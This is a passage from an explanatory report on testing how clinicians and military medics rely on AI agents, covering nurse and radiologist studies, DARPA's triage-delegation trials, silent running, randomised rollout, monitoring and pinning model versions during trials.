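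A hospital can combine results like these with its own records. Suppose its agent is always either at its best, improving performance by 60%, or at its worst, reducing it by 108%. The agent raises average performance as long as it is at its worst less than 36% of the time. If it is at its worst for one patient in 20, the average gain is about 52%, but the nurse can no longer tell whether that one patient is having an emergency. Morey and colleagues object to average scores for this reason. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), they propose that safety-critical settings should, at a minimum, test people and AI together and test them over the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

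The study had 462 participants but only ten cases, so the results for the most misleading predictions can rest on only a few patients, who may have been unusual in other ways. Its twelve licensed nurses are also too few to show how much experience protects against an AI's mistakes. The researchers write in AI Frontiers that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from those mistakes, but the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did recover more often. The study also measured ratings of concern rather than decisions, and a nurse who gives a patient a 4 may still go and check on them.

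Despite these limits, the design lets a hospital estimate what happens when its own agent fails, which it can't do from a single average. Morey and colleagues admit that their method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm. They also warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, since no test finds them all, and recommend helping staff to recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

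### Medics who hand over triage

In the nursing study, the researchers knew which patients had needed emergency care. Battlefield triage, the decision about whom to treat first after an attack, often has no right answer to check decisions against. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) describes triage choices of this kind as decisions on which experts will disagree. In the Moment, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, studies whether medics are more willing to delegate them to an AI that shares their priorities.

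The researchers first present medics with scenarios that reveal their priorities, such as how far they favour casualties from their own unit or blame a patient for causing the incident. They then show each medic decisions by an AI that matches these priorities, one that opposes them and an unadjusted baseline. The medic rates their trust in each decision-maker and chooses which they would rather delegate to.

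McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 American military medical personnel. The medics trusted an AI more when its decisions were more like their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity explained about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when forced to choose, they picked the matched AI over the baseline 85% of the time. Both results can hold because someone who trusts one AI only slightly more than another can still choose it every time.

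McVay and colleagues also checked whether the written scenarios predicted behaviour in a more realistic setting. In virtual reality, medics could move around and treat casualties as they wished. The priorities measured in the scenarios predicted, among other things, the order in which they treated patients. This is useful evidence that the scenarios measured real priorities, although the casualties were simulated.

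Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the same methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the procedure but reports no results. Participants worked through scenarios at a desk and then in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a lead medic and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

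Because participants in the British trials did not know they were delegating to software, the researchers could study the effect of shared priorities without interference from algorithm aversion. In service, though, medics will presumably know, and they may be as wary of software as the Israeli personnel were. The trials may therefore reveal a mechanism but overestimate how often medics would delegate. Researchers could measure any overestimate by telling a random half of the participants the truth at the start.

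More delegation is not necessarily better, either. Kitware, which builds AI for the programme, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase aims to raise the preference for matched AI over a baseline from 60% to 85%. An agent could reach this target by making bad decisions if its user would have made the same ones. If a medic puts their own unit first, the matched agent will too, and a wounded stranger will wait longer. To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers would have to include some cases on which experts do agree, such as whether to treat a severed artery before a sprained ankle, and have the agent get a few of them wrong.

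### From the laboratory to routine use

Studies of agents in real work are still scarce. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that can carry out tasks by itself, found 13 reports that met its criteria. Only two tested a live workflow with nurses, and none examined who is accountable for an AI-related error. The table outlines five steps that could fill this gap.

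| Step | What it can reveal | In medicine | In targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task analysis with practitioners | What people check, and what information they use | Feasible | Feasible for researchers with security clearance |
| Simulation | How people respond to rare or planted errors | Feasible | Feasible in exercises, whose organisers know the right answers |
| Silent running | How accurate the agent is on local cases | Feasible; tests and follow-up supply most answers | Feasible, but many right answers never arrive |
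| Randomised introduction | How the agent changes decisions and outcomes | Feasible | Mostly limited to exercises and the order of introduction |
| Monitoring | New faults, lost skill and changing habits | Feasible if hospitals keep the records | Feasible internally; outsiders rarely see the records |

**Task analysis.** Researchers who watch and interview practitioners before designing an experiment can avoid testing a task that practitioners don't do. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) learned this late, as they describe in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*. They asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from images, one after another, with an AI system's help. "We don't actually work this way," a senior clinician told them. Dentists also consider whether a patient smokes or wears braces, and the participants said they would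 consult the AI only on difficult cases.

One of the system's safeguards may also have backfired. To discourage over-reliance, one version revealed the AI's information step by step, but participants moved slightly further towards its advice than when they saw everything at once. One participant said that this version seemed to have "a machine that thinks". With ten participants the difference could easily be chance, but a hospital would want to know about it before a large trial. Turchi and colleagues suggest giving participants the patient's history in future studies, even if the AI can't use it, so that clinicians have their usual information.

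*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) also used interviews with triage experts about how they make decisions to help choose which priorities to study. In targeting, interviews could establish whether the officer who approves a strike normally sees the original imagery or only a summary.

At a realistic base rate, the errors that matter are rare, so researchers need many cases to observe them. In our screening programme, 20 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, and the agent misses two of them. To see how radiologists respond to 100 missed cancers, researchers would need 50,000 readings. If they added one scan with a cancer the agent misses to every 100 ordinary scans, they would need fewer than 10,000. The share of scans with cancer would rise only from 2% to about 3%, so radiologists would have little reason to change how they work.

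In a simulated targeting exercise, unlike in live operations, the organisers decide who is a fighter, so they can count every wrongful strike and every missed target. Some villages in the exercise should contain no fighters. Otherwise it will have the same weakness as Smith's sonar searches, in which there was always something to find.

An agent can be run silently, processing live cases without anyone seeing its output. This shows how often the agent would be wrong and can set limits on how much it could help, but it can't show how people would respond to it. Suppose 60 women in a screening programme have cancer. Radiologists find 48 of the cancers and the silent agent finds 50, including 44 that the radiologists also found. Six cancers were therefore found only by the agent, and four only by the radiologists. If the agent's only effect is to draw radiologists towards its answers, they will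 find between 44 and 54 cancers once they can see its marks. A reader study can then estimate where in that range they are likely to fall.

*Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* recommends that hospitals check an algorithm in their own environment, for example with a test deployment, before they sign a contract. A silent test, in which the algorithm runs but clinicians don't see its output, could have revealed that the sepsis model missed two thirds of cases before any clinician depended on it. Silent testing raises an ethical problem if the agent flags a cancer that the radiologist has cleared. A hospital can deal with this by having a second radiologist promptly review the cases where the agent and the first radiologist disagree.

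An army can run targeting software silently beside its analysts too, but agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right, because both may use the same outdated database. A target's identity may never become clear if nobody strikes, and a strike can destroy the evidence. Targets who are identified are unlikely to be typical, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often the software is wrong.

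Hospitals can assign patients, clinicians or whole clinics at random to work with the agent. Assigning clinicians is often more practical than assigning patients, because a doctor who has learned something from the agent can't forget it when treating a patient without the agent. However, each patient then provides less information. The Kenyan trial had about 94 patients for each clinician. If 1% of the variation in outcomes were due to differences between clinicians, its 9,691 patients would provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones.

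Randomly withholding advice during live strikes would be hard to reconcile with the duty to take feasible precautions. An army could still randomise the order in which its headquarters receive new software, and compare how long officers spend on each target. When waiting is safe, it could also have an independent team review a random sample of approved targets before the strike. If the team found ten of 200 targets unsound, the army could estimate that roughly 5% of its approvals are unsound, with a margin of error from about 2% to 9%, and it would have stopped ten bad strikes. The estimate would depend on the team's judgement and would not cover urgent strikes.

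**Monitoring.** Once an agent is in routine use, a hospital knows less and less about how well its staff would do without it. The hospital could ask doctors to record a provisional answer before seeing the agent's advice in a random sample of cases, say one in 20. No patient would go without the agent's help, and the hospital would learn whether doctors' unaided skill was declining and whether they could still tell good advice from bad.

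Targeting software could log what the officer saw, which sources they opened and how long they took. Investigators would need that record after a strike like the one in Minab. Secrecy would keep most outside researchers from using the logs, but inspectors with security clearance could examine them and publish error rates without naming targets.

### Running a trial while the model changes

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. They cover every stage of a trial, from stating in advance how the AI might fail to publishing the data. The paper describes the guidelines as a starting point for a standard and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

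According to one guideline, researchers should state exactly how far their result extends by naming the people, the task, the version of the AI, the comparison and the period. For Qazi's trial, they would state that the physicians had training in AI and worked on written cases, that the model was GPT-4o, and that the trial compared flawed suggestions with correct ones.

Other guidelines are harder to follow when the participants are experts. The paper recommends treating a new finding as established only if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. It also suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, a simple trial would need about 590 participants. Testing whether the effect differs between novices and experts would take about four times as many, or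 roughly 2,400. Dratsch's team had 27 radiologists. Researchers can partly compensate for having few experts by asking each one to judge many cases both with and without the agent, but advice on one case may influence how the expert responds to the next. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design such studies.

Such a strict standard of proof makes sense for a claim that an agent helps, since hospitals may spend millions based on that claim. But if a trial suggests that an agent causes nurses to miss emergencies, patients could die while researchers wait for near certainty. The threshold rule applies to evidence about agents as well as to scans, so a hospital might reasonably pause a system on weaker evidence than it would need to buy one. The guidelines partly allow for this by asking researchers to report all harms,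 including those that are not statistically significant.

The most awkward problem is that the AI may change before the trial ends. If researchers use a model over the internet, the company can update it without telling them, so patients at the start and end of the trial receive different treatments under the same name. The guidelines recommend using one version throughout, called pinning the version. This keeps the comparison consistent, but hospitals may be using a newer model by the time the results appear. The Kenyan trial, for example, enrolled its last patients in July 2025 and appeared in 2026. Pinning could also deny patients in the trial an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

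If an update to the AI is unavoidable, researchers can give it to a random half of the clinicians first. They can then compare the new version with the old one, and each version with no AI.

Results from studies that vary the quality of advice, like the one by Morey and colleagues, should also stay useful for longer, because they describe how people respond to good and bad predictions, whichever model made them. When a new model arrives, a hospital can run it on stored cases to see how often it is right, and combine this with what it already knows about how its nurses respond to right and wrong predictions. But a better model may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Before relying on what it knows from the old model, the hospital should collect some of the new model's real mistakes and test whether its nurses still catch as many of them.
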